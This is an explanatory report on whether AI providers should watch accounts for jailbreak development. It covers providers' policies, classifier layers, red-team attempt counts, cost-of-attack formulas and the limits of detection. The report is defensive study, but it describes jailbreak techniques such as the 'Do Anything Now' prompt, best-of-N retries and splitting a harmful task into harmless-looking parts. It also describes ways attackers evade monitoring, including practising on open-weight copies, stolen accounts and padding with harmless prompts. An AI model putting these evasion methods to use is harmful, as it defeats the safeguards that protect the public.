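# Should AI providers monitor their users to catch attacks on models while they are being developed?

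## What it means to develop an attack on an AI model, and what providers watch now

AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large models on their own computers. People use these models through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests. Providers add safeguards meant to stop the models from giving harmful help, and some users try to defeat these safeguards. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and finding one usually takes a lot of trial and error. Because the model runs on the provider's computers, the failed attempts pass through the provider's systems too, and a provider that looks for them may be able to step in before anyone has a working attack.

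Safety researchers also try to break models to find their weaknesses, and in a provider's records their attempts look much like attackers' attempts. A provider that watches closely for attackers will therefore also catch some of these researchers. Providers, governments, researchers and customers disagree about how closely providers should watch and what they should do when they find something.

### How a request passes through the safeguards

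Developers train AI models to refuse requests they consider dangerous, so a model asked for instructions to make a bomb will normally refuse. Developers have also added classifiers, smaller automated systems that label a request or response as harmful or harmless. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classifiers can examine the user's input, the model's output, or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while turning the input into the output. A harmful request then has to get past several systems instead of one.

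Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, its main model, instructed or further trained to spot particular violations, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude*. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, says the company may delay a response to a suspicious user while it runs further tests. If the request fails them, the user receives no text.

A provider can also review conversations after they happen, which is too late to withhold an answer but allows more than one message to be considered. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag interactions that look suspicious. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, refer the case for closer investigation or close the account, and the company notifies the police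 when they see an imminent and credible risk to others. The document is mostly about violence, but its reason for looking at patterns, that a message can seem harmless alone but look worse beside others, also applies to attacks on safeguards.

A jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in extra text that gets the model to answer. The early "Do Anything Now" prompt for ChatGPT is a classic example. Users could attach it to almost any request, such as one about hacking, weapons or sex, and the model would comply. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text works across many different requests, and nonuniversal when it works for only one or a few.

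Universal jailbreaks have become much harder to find, though not reliably so. CNAS reports that in January 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defenses in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming (testing that tries to make a model fail), though they did find nonuniversal ones. They made 198,000 attempts, almost two a minute, which gives some idea of how much traffic a serious search can produce. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

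Attack development is this repeated testing, not the use of the finished attack, which may take a single message. Some attacks need little development, or little on any one service. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a simple prompt that researchers at the security firm Mindgard used to get violent and sexual images from xAI's Grok. The prompt never explicitly asked for them, and it had already worked on ChatGPT. When a jailbreak carries over like this, the second provider's records may contain very little of the trial and error.

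### Three activities that all get called attacks

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids, in separate clauses, three things that news reports tend to conflate. Users may not bypass the model's guardrails (for instance, by jailbreaking it), train another AI model on its outputs without permission, or use it to break into other people's computers.

Jailbreaking targets a model's safeguards, so developing a jailbreak tends to produce refusals and near-identical retries. Model extraction, also called distillation, targets the model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk to train a copy. Every question can be innocent, but the volume stands out. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to forbid extraction, and its *Usage policies* (2026) also give a safety reason: a copy can acquire a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

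When someone hacks a system with a model's help, the victim is someone other than the provider. Whether the hacking is wrong often depends on facts missing from the conversation, such as who owns the system. Anthropic therefore permits security testing on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorization to test.

These activities can overlap. In June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Officials feared the jailbreak would be used for hacking. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access to it. The seriousness of the flaw remained in dispute, and CNAS quotes Anthropic's description of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The debate over catching attacks during their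 development is mainly about jailbreaks, but extraction and hacking are useful comparisons because providers also watch for them, using different signs.

### What the terms of service permit

All five of the main Western providers forbid users to bypass safeguards. They differ in the exceptions.

OpenAI's current policy, in force since November 20, 2026, prohibits both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", as did its *Usage policies* (2025). The word "unsolicited" makes permission depend on whether OpenAI asked for the test, whatever the tester's motives or methods. The company may grant partners exceptions case by case, but its example is national security, and it does not mention safety research. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public program to pay people who report safety flaws, but it excluded jailbreaks. It does occasionally run private campaigns on particular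 harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join.

Anthropic's wording is a little more open because it bars jailbreaking "without prior authorization", which at least implies that someone can ask for it. The company also runs verification programs through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. These programs help people such as biologists get answers that the model would otherwise block, but they don't meet the needs of a jailbreak researcher, who wants to know whether the blocks work.

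Google's general terms (2026), effective July 30, prohibit "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" except within Google's own safety and bug testing programs. (Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that the model will read.) Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) contains probably the most generous sentence that any of the five has written on the subject, which says the company may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. But Google decides whether to make an exception, and a researcher who relied on that sentence would still breach the general terms.

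xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. In the policy effective August 14, SpaceXSI (2026) forbids jailbreaking and adversarial prompting, and makes room for circumvention only by members of an official red team or people with its official written consent.

The French provider Mistral added a rule against circumvention later. Its *Usage Policy* (2025) had none, but by April 2026 the company had banned trying to "circumvent security protections and AI safety filters", as an archived copy in ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention* shows. The clause has no research exception. The 2025 policy did not cover Mistral's open-source models or products on a customer's own machines. Someone who downloads an open model and attacks it at home leaves Mistral no records to monitor, so the question of monitoring arises only for models that people use through a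 provider's service.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit independent work on how easily guardrails break, however important it might be. That slightly overstates the current terms, most of which allow such work with advance permission, though the permission has to come from the company being tested. The researchers read documents and did no interviews, so the study doesn't show how often providers enforce these clauses against researchers.

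### What providers disclose about monitoring

OpenAI gives the most detailed account of how monitoring leads to a penalty, at least for customers of its API. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If an organization repeatedly reaches the high levels, it gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. A business that serves many people through one account can give each of them a coded identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a person flagged by mistake stays blocked. For now, the company applies these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. In ChatGPT, it usually responds more mildly, with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans users only in a "very limited set of circumstances", according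 to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

Anthropic says its staff may warn users they suspect of violations, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access. It also says being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation", which should reassure people whose ordinary work sets off classifiers. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated statement, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action, and human review of harder cases.

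Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). Roughly one appeal in 35 succeeded, which could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviewers were hard to persuade. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many of the banned users were developing jailbreaks.

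Google is the most explicit that it looks for attacks on safeguards. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that automated systems and human reviewers try to detect attempts to circumvent safety protections, among other things. *Abuse monitoring* says that Google automatically scans all use of the Gemini API, and that staff review a project if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. It may first email the customer to ask about the work, and it closes accounts only as a last resort.

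The other two disclose much less. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) reserve the right to monitor use "through automated means" but give no further detail. SpaceXSI warns that violations can lead to suspension or termination but does not describe how it finds them. None of the five discloses how many flags it takes for an account to look like an attacker's rather than a curious user's. If that number were public, attackers would stay just below it, but keeping it private means researchers don't know it either.

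### The range of choices

A provider could settle on any of these policies:

1. Judge single messages only. Each request passes or fails on its own, and nobody adds up the failures. A user who fails 199 times and then succeeds has produced 199 refusals and one ordinary-looking answer.
2. Monitor accounts automatically. Software counts flags across an account's history and responds to a pattern with a warning, a delay or a limit. No employee needs to read anything.
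3. Monitor, with protection for researchers. The counting goes on, but people who test models under stated rules keep their accounts, or get approval beforehand.
4. Monitor, with human investigation and bans. Staff read flagged conversations, look for other accounts belonging to the same person and close them.

A provider can protect researchers and still have people investigate users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already investigate and ban users, and they make exceptions for people they have approved.

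The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring across traffic instead of one exchange at a time. Judging by their practice, providers broadly agree and want to decide the exceptions themselves. Many outside researchers accept rules on testing but want protection that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed binding promises of such protection after a review found that none of seven leading developers offered it comprehensively, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Davidson and colleagues want a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, with ethical oversight. Customers with confidential material would prefer that providers judge only single messages. Some want zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs, which leaves it very little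 history to examine.

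## What a provider gains by catching an attack while it is being built

A jailbreak is easier to detect while someone is developing it than once it works. Development produces many failed attempts. In most of them, the model refuses or a classifier blocks the answer, and the provider's systems can record every refusal and block. A finished jailbreak gets past the safeguards, so no classifier flags it, and the person using it may need to send only one message, which gives the provider perhaps only one chance to catch them.

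### How many attempts an attack takes

In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic explains to business customers why it stores their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. It argues that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests", such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that one version gets through. Any one variation might pass for a strange question from an ordinary user, but hundreds from the same account are hard to explain that way.

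Anthropic has also published figures on how long the search takes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the company's classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as a model without safeguards would give.

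| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attempts per high-risk attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the user's input and the model's output | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

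The last row is the 1,700-hour test from January 2026 in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk attack took its finder 30 hours. With so few successes, the differences between the rows could be partly luck, and the researchers also changed the questions and payments along the way. Still, against every version, the testers as a group made tens of thousands of attempts for each serious attack they found. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third version of the classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

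Ordinary customers rarely set these classifiers off. When Anthropic ran the final version silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged one in 2,000 requests. A long run of blocked requests from one account would therefore stand out.

An attacker may also have to keep working after the first success. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks of a kind that had beaten the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A model that impaired is of little use to someone who wants reliable instructions for making a weapon, and improving the attack takes more attempts. These later attempts may raise fewer flags, though, because the attacker already knows roughly what gets through.

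Automated searches are even larger. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search for universal jailbreaks took between 660,000 and 800,000 queries. The search drew many flags and ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. AISI bases its recommendation to monitor across traffic on these findings.

### What the provider can do with an early warning

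A provider that catches an attack while it is being built can close the account before the attack works. It can also study the attempts that nearly worked and train its classifiers to block them.

Stopping one developer can matter a great deal, because other people can use a jailbreak that they could never have found. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported on Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals. Security researchers had found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Its subscribers don't have to develop anything, so the only trail of failed attempts would be in the history of whoever built the jailbreak.

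Anthropic designed its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 expecting some attacks to succeed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it suspected that no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to use monitoring to find and shut down any that worked. The statement describes monitoring mainly as a way to catch successful attacks, but a provider that uses it to close attackers' accounts during development also makes jailbreaks harder to produce.

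Stored records also help a provider check claims that its model has been jailbroken. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the published outputs had not come from the model, according to the journalist Eduard Kovacs. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous material out of it. These findings are the company's own account of records that outsiders can't inspect.

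### How bans raise the price of an attack

The case for deterrence starts from the fact that a monitor can miss most harmful requests and still catch most attackers, if each attacker has to make many requests. Suppose someone needs 100 harmful answers to build a biological weapon. The provider's monitor sends the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests to human reviewers, and each harmful request has a 5% chance of being among them. The chance that the monitor misses all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider would catch this person about 99.4% of the time. If it had also checked the person's identity, it could enforce a ban and give the police a name.

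This calculation overstates the chance of catching a finished attack. It treats the 100 requests as independent, but a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, so the attacker may get all 100 answers unnoticed. The assumption is more reasonable during development, when the attacker does not yet know what the monitor misses. Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, about one would get through on average if 200 people tried. A provider could therefore tighten its checks or close the service once it had more than a few serious investigations open at the same time.

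Most people who lose an account can open another, so the deterrent depends on what a replacement costs. If an attack needs N flagged attempts, the provider closes an account after k flags, and each replacement costs c, the attacker has to pay about

cost = c × N / k

Suppose building an attack raises 10,000 flags (N) and the provider bans an account after 20 (k). (If one in twenty of the 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's test had raised a flag, N would have been 9,900.) The attacker would use up 500 accounts. If each account costs $10, for a new email address and phone number, the total is $5,000. If the provider checks identity documents and a usable false identity costs $500, the total is $250,000.

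A provider can raise N with better classifiers, lower k with stricter rules, and raise c with identity checks. Halving k doubles the attacker's cost but also halves the number of flags an innocent user can collect before losing an account.

An honest researcher who has one verified identity and will not buy a false one has to stop after k attempts. In the example, that is 20 attempts out of 10,000, or 0.2% of the work. The rule can therefore end an independent researcher's project, while a criminal can continue by paying for false identities.

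### From added effort to an estimate of risk

The harm a provider prevents by raising the cost of an attack from $5,000 to $250,000 depends on how many people would have paid the lower amount but would not pay the higher one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this, with effort measured in time instead of money. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one is for a hypothetical developer and concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. In the invented example above, identity checks would move the attack from well within a novice's budget to far beyond it.

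Their model takes its inputs from three places:

- Experts on the threat estimate how many people attempt a given kind of attack each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), how long people are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed without AI after a given amount of time.
- Tests of the model without safeguards show how much it improves those chances, and how many harmful requests a user would make per day (Q).
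- A red team measures the time it takes to evade the safeguards for a given number of requests. For r requests, call this time E(r).

The developer then calculates the yearly harm if nobody had the model. For each length of time someone might keep trying, it multiplies the share of people who would try for that long by their chance of success. It adds the results and multiplies the total by a and D.

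Next, it repeats the calculation for the model with safeguards. A user who makes Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests of an unguarded model. With safeguards, the same user reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days. If P is the chance of success with the unguarded model and S the chance with the guarded one, then

S(r/Q + E(r)) = P(r/Q)

The safeguards make people wait longer for the finished instructions, and some people give up, but the instructions are just as useful to those who get them. The resulting estimate is how much more harm occurs each year with the guarded model than without it.

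Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack each year. With an unguarded model, 30 of them persist for the required eight weeks and each has a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is three a year. If evading safeguards adds 12 weeks, and only five people persist for the full 20 with the same 10% chance, the expected number falls to 0.5. If 0.2 a year would have succeeded without any AI, the safeguards reduce the successes the model adds from 2.8 a year to 0.3.

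Bans enter the model as part of E(r), and Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring their effect separately. A red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and its results would be erratic. So the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them whenever they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for methods that would be illegal to try, such as using a stolen identity. The penalty is c in the earlier formula, measured in hours.

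A provider could find out what monitoring contributes by running the same model with and without the penalty for bans. Clymer and colleagues don't do this for any real product. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they say that some of its six assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions that are more likely to overstate risk than understate it. One assumption is that AI affects the danger only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Another is that users faced with safeguards will make the same requests in the same order as they would without them, but a real attacker might ask for only the hardest parts.

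They also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices still need a long time to carry out their plans. A provider that could respond within a month would have enough time. But if a jailbreak let someone do large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too long. Developing the jailbreak might then be the only stage slow enough for the provider to interrupt, so early detection is most useful where harm would follow quickly.

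### Cases that providers have caught

OpenAI's best example of catching something early is a malware operation described in *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025). A Russian-speaking developer hid malware in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a tool for video game players. The developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it. OpenAI found the accounts anyway and banned them, and the company hosting the code took it down. OpenAI thought it had caught the operation "in what looked like its early stages", although the malware was probably already in circulation.

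Counting flags per account would probably have missed this person, who never used an account long enough to collect many. OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how it connected the accounts.

*Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another, less careful operator, who used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code in one conversation after another. OpenAI took this as a sign of continuing development instead of occasional testing. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for components one at a time, each of which looked harmless on its own. The history of the accounts made the purpose clearer, but OpenAI also relied on the operator's posts about the work in a Telegram channel for criminals. OpenAI could not verify what happened to the code outside ChatGPT.

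Anthropic's newest collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Some of the operations it describes were well past planning when Anthropic stopped them. One group of hackers stole an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

These cases show that account records can reveal a project spread over many conversations, but they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas, including hacking, fraud, biological misuse and model extraction, and jailbreak development isn't one of them. In the two OpenAI cases, people were using the model to help build malware, and most of what they left behind was code.

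The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they can't report attackers they never noticed. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers therefore can't work out from these reports what share of attackers a company catches, how early it usually catches them, or how many harmless users it investigates.

Even a published case may not be a clear success. The same report includes five cases in which Anthropic banned accounts over biological research that, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, could aid the development of weapons. Such research also has peaceful uses, and a ban doesn't show what the researchers intended.

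### How attackers can stay out of sight

An attacker can do much of the work on a private machine. Anyone can download open-weight models, so a careful attacker could use them to build a rough copy of a provider's defenses, develop an attack against the copy, and try only the most promising versions on the real service. In the invented example, moving 90% of the failures to a private machine cuts N from 10,000 to 1,000. Even with identity checks, the bill drops from $250,000 to $25,000, which a novice with just under $30,000 could pay. How much this helps depends on how well attacks developed on the copy work against the real service. The attacker can't download the provider's own classifiers, so at least some of the testing has to happen where the provider can see it.

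Stolen accounts have a similar effect on c. The hackers with the stolen API key did not need a false identity, because they had a real customer's. Attackers can also divide their work among providers, so that each provider sees only part of the project. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people it investigates seldom use only one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model.

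Some attacks need hardly any development. According to Anthropic, the technique that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Programmers routinely make such requests. Anthropic says the technique revealed nothing that weaker models could not also find, which fits the idea that easy jailbreaks tend to be minor. This is only a tendency, however, as AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took just six hours to develop. That is long enough for an automated limit to take effect but possibly too short for a human review.

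Anthropic's proposals for grading jailbreaks help show which ones monitoring can catch. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suggested scoring a jailbreak as more severe if it works on the first or second try than if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. A later Anthropic draft separates the effort of using a jailbreak from the difficulty of finding it. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find gets the lowest score for discoverability, even if anyone could use it afterward. Monitoring during development should work best against this kind of jailbreak, since the search is long and the finished attack is easy to pass on, but it can do little about a technique that is already public.

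Attackers may also finish a jailbreak and then not use it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, explains why this could be rational. Using a jailbreak makes it more likely that the provider will discover and fix it, while waiting allows the attacker to use it on a more capable model. Suppose that a jailbreak's chance of still working halves every h months, and that its value grows by its original amount every d months. After a wait of w months, its expected value, relative to using it today, is

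2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/d)

The expected value is highest when w is about 1.44h − d, or zero if that number is negative. The essay takes d to be 4.3 months, based on a measure of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. If a jailbreak's chance of working halves every year, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. If the chance halves every three months or faster, the attacker gains almost nothing by waiting and should use the jailbreak at once.

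The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software flaws, but gives no direct evidence of it. If they are, a provider that sees few serious attacks today can't conclude that its safeguards work. Monitoring could still catch these groups, but only while they are developing the jailbreaks. A provider that deletes ordinary conversations after 30 or 55 days would have no record of the failed attempts 13 months later.

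## How a single account comes under suspicion

Account-level monitoring means judging an account by its whole history instead of one message at a time. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, publishes a description of how it does this:

1. Classifiers read prompts and answers, sort harmful content into categories and rate its severity.
2. Software scores the customer's pattern of use. The score rises with the number of flags, their severity and any sign that the behavior is deliberate.
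3. A further review checks a sample of the flagged exchanges. An AI model normally does this, and an employee may step in if the model isn't confident enough.
4. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Customers who don't, or whose abuse is severe or keeps recurring, may lose access.

The scoring step is the most likely to catch attack development. Microsoft gives "recurring jailbreak attempts" as its example of conduct that indicates intent. Repeated attempts are reasonable evidence that someone means to get past the safeguards, but a researcher testing the safeguards also means to get past them.

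Microsoft doesn't publish its weights or its threshold. A simple rule, with invented numbers, might give each flag 1, 3 or 10 points according to severity, and double the points if the request closely resembles one the model has already refused. An account would go to review at 100 points. A novelist who gets two severe flags while researching a thriller would have 20 points. Someone who has a severe request refused and then sends five reworded copies would have 110.

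*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for close similarity among rejected prompts, which it calls "a strong indicator of iterative jailbreak attempts". It also suggests watching for abrupt changes of purpose, such as a move from harmless questions to requests for sensitive data.

Outsiders can see little of how providers apply such rules. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 ChatGPT sessions that repeatedly set off copyright refusals. No account warnings followed, and each new session began as if the earlier ones had not happened. The paper suggests that ChatGPT handled each session separately, but notes that account-level systems might work over longer periods. OpenAI may also care much less about repeated copyright requests than about repeated questions on nerve agents.

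### Which mistakes add up

Counting flags across an account filters out random false alarms, but it magnifies the error when a person's legitimate work repeatedly sets off the classifier. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged ordinary requests at random, at their measured rate of one in 2,000, a person who sent 2,000 requests a month would get about one flag and would have almost no chance of getting 20. But flags aren't random, and a microbiologist whose daily work sets off the classifier once in 50 requests would get about 40 flags in 2,000 requests.

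Business accounts can collect many flags just because they send many requests. If one harmless request in 2,000 is flagged, a company that sends a million requests a month for its customers would collect 500 flags even if no customer were an attacker. A provider therefore has to look at the share of requests that are flagged, or score each end user separately if the company supplies coded identifiers for them.

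A filter can make even a strange mistake repeatedly. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's help site, a customer described a bot that sent automatic reports. A user had switched the reports off and then asked for one on the tenth of each month. Azure's filter blocked the request as a jailbreak. If many people made similar requests to that bot, the customer's account could build up a record of recurring jailbreak attempts.

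OpenAI's cybersecurity models have their own thresholds, which carry the same risk. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the system is still being calibrated and may sometimes flag legitimate security research. Customers who temporarily lose access can appeal.

### Detectors that compare a user's queries

The idea of catching an attack through its failed attempts predates ChatGPT and comes from work on image classifiers. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing a picture in ways a person would barely notice. An attacker who can't download the classifier has to find the right change by submitting many nearly identical pictures.

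In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that stored each account's recent queries and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average difference was too small, the system flagged the query and could close the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures and noted that a real service might need a lower rate.

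The researchers tried two standard attacks. One needed about 325,000 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, while the other needed about 14,700 and set off 288. Both eventually fooled the classifier, but an attacker who lost an account at each detection would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts. When the researchers disguised the queries, for example by changing each picture's brightness, the attacks still set off at least a hundred detections on average. The detector could not catch attacks developed entirely on another model.

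*Blacklight* (2020) later reported that the original detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, which meant a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that the detectors that followed were still not secure. Harmless queries can also resemble each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a customer submitting stills from a security camera.

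### When the harmful task is split up

Similarity between requests is a less reliable sign in text, because a user can split a harmful task into questions that have little in common. OpenAI said in its October 2025 threat report that a meaningful share of malicious activity consists of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

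In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this tactic works and whether a monitor can detect it. They needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and well-guarded models would refuse. From 4,800 candidates they kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. Their simulated attacker used a weak model to split each question into innocent-looking parts, put the parts to a stronger model, and combine the replies. On the biology questions, the attacker got the right answer 1.3% of the time by asking GPT-5 directly, 18.7% with the best of four jailbreak methods, and 50.6% by splitting the questions up.

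The researchers then tested detectors on single prompts and measured the results by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split-up questions. After training on examples of each attack, it scored 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

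To judge whole accounts, Brown and colleagues kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 out of as many as 400, and gave them to a model that decided whether the user was harmful. They didn't use the simpler method of keeping the latest prompts because an attacker could have displaced incriminating prompts by sending harmless ones. The trained Llama Guard improved slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at relating the prompts to one another. Attackers who mixed in enough harmless prompts could still raise the false positive rate considerably.

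This is moderately good news for monitoring attack development, since jailbreak attempts were easier to detect than split-up tasks. But the test assumed that the provider could trace all of a user's prompts to one account. It also labeled users by the questions they asked, so a researcher who sent the forbidden questions to test the model would have counted as harmful. The results don't show whether a detector could tell that researcher from an attacker.

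A different approach is to track what the user has obtained. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, had experts list the components of particular attacks. For phishing, these might include a fake login page and a convincing email. Their detector reads only the model's answers, records which components an account has collected across all its sessions, and flags the account when it has enough of them. On 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when each session was checked separately.

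Magnet would do little to catch someone who is still developing a jailbreak. Failed attempts mostly produce refusals, and a refusal contains no components. A provider that wants to catch people before they succeed has to count the attempts themselves, which again risks flagging people who make the same attempts for good reasons.

### Rare attackers, and testers who look like them

A detector can perform well in an experiment and still flag mostly innocent people in real use. This is because experiments often use similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases, but on a real service the base rate, the share of users who are attackers, is tiny.

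Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts, including 100 attackers and 2,000 legitimate testers who send much the same messages as the attackers. The detector flags 90% of each group and 0.1% of everyone else.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Legitimate testers | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| Everyone else | 9,997,900 | 0.1% | about 9,998 |
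| Total | 10,000,000 | | about 11,888 |

Only 90 of the 11,888 flagged accounts, or about 0.8%, belong to attackers, even though the detector is excellent. Its AUC would be at least 0.9, higher than the best account-level result from Brown and colleagues, though the harmless users in their study were harder to tell apart from the harmful ones.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found the same effect in related detectors, which look for malicious instructions hidden in text. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of one detector's alarms were correct, but this fell to 7% when one in a thousand was. Attackers in the invented example are rarer still, at one in 100,000.

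*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) judges monitors by how many attacks they catch while raising false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless conversations. That limit may be fine for comparing monitors, but a provider that flagged 10% of 10 million accounts would have a million to review.

A better classifier helps up to a point. If the detector flagged 0.01% of ordinary users instead of 0.1%, about 1,000 of them would remain on the list, and attackers would make up 3.1% of it. If it never flagged an ordinary user, the list would contain 90 attackers and 1,800 testers, and the attackers' share would be 4.8%. Catching every attacker wouldn't raise it further, because the detector would then catch every tester too. With A attackers and T testers who send the same messages, the attackers' share of the list can't exceed

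A / (A + T)

This formula doesn't include the quality of the classifier. Once the list excludes ordinary users, the provider can improve it only with information that isn't in the messages, such as who the person is, what the work is for, or what the person does later.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied a similar problem. It tested detectors of whether someone has taken control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the rest were plainly harmless, 11.7% of one detector's alarms were correct. That figure fell to 3.9% when all the harmless cases resembled attacks.

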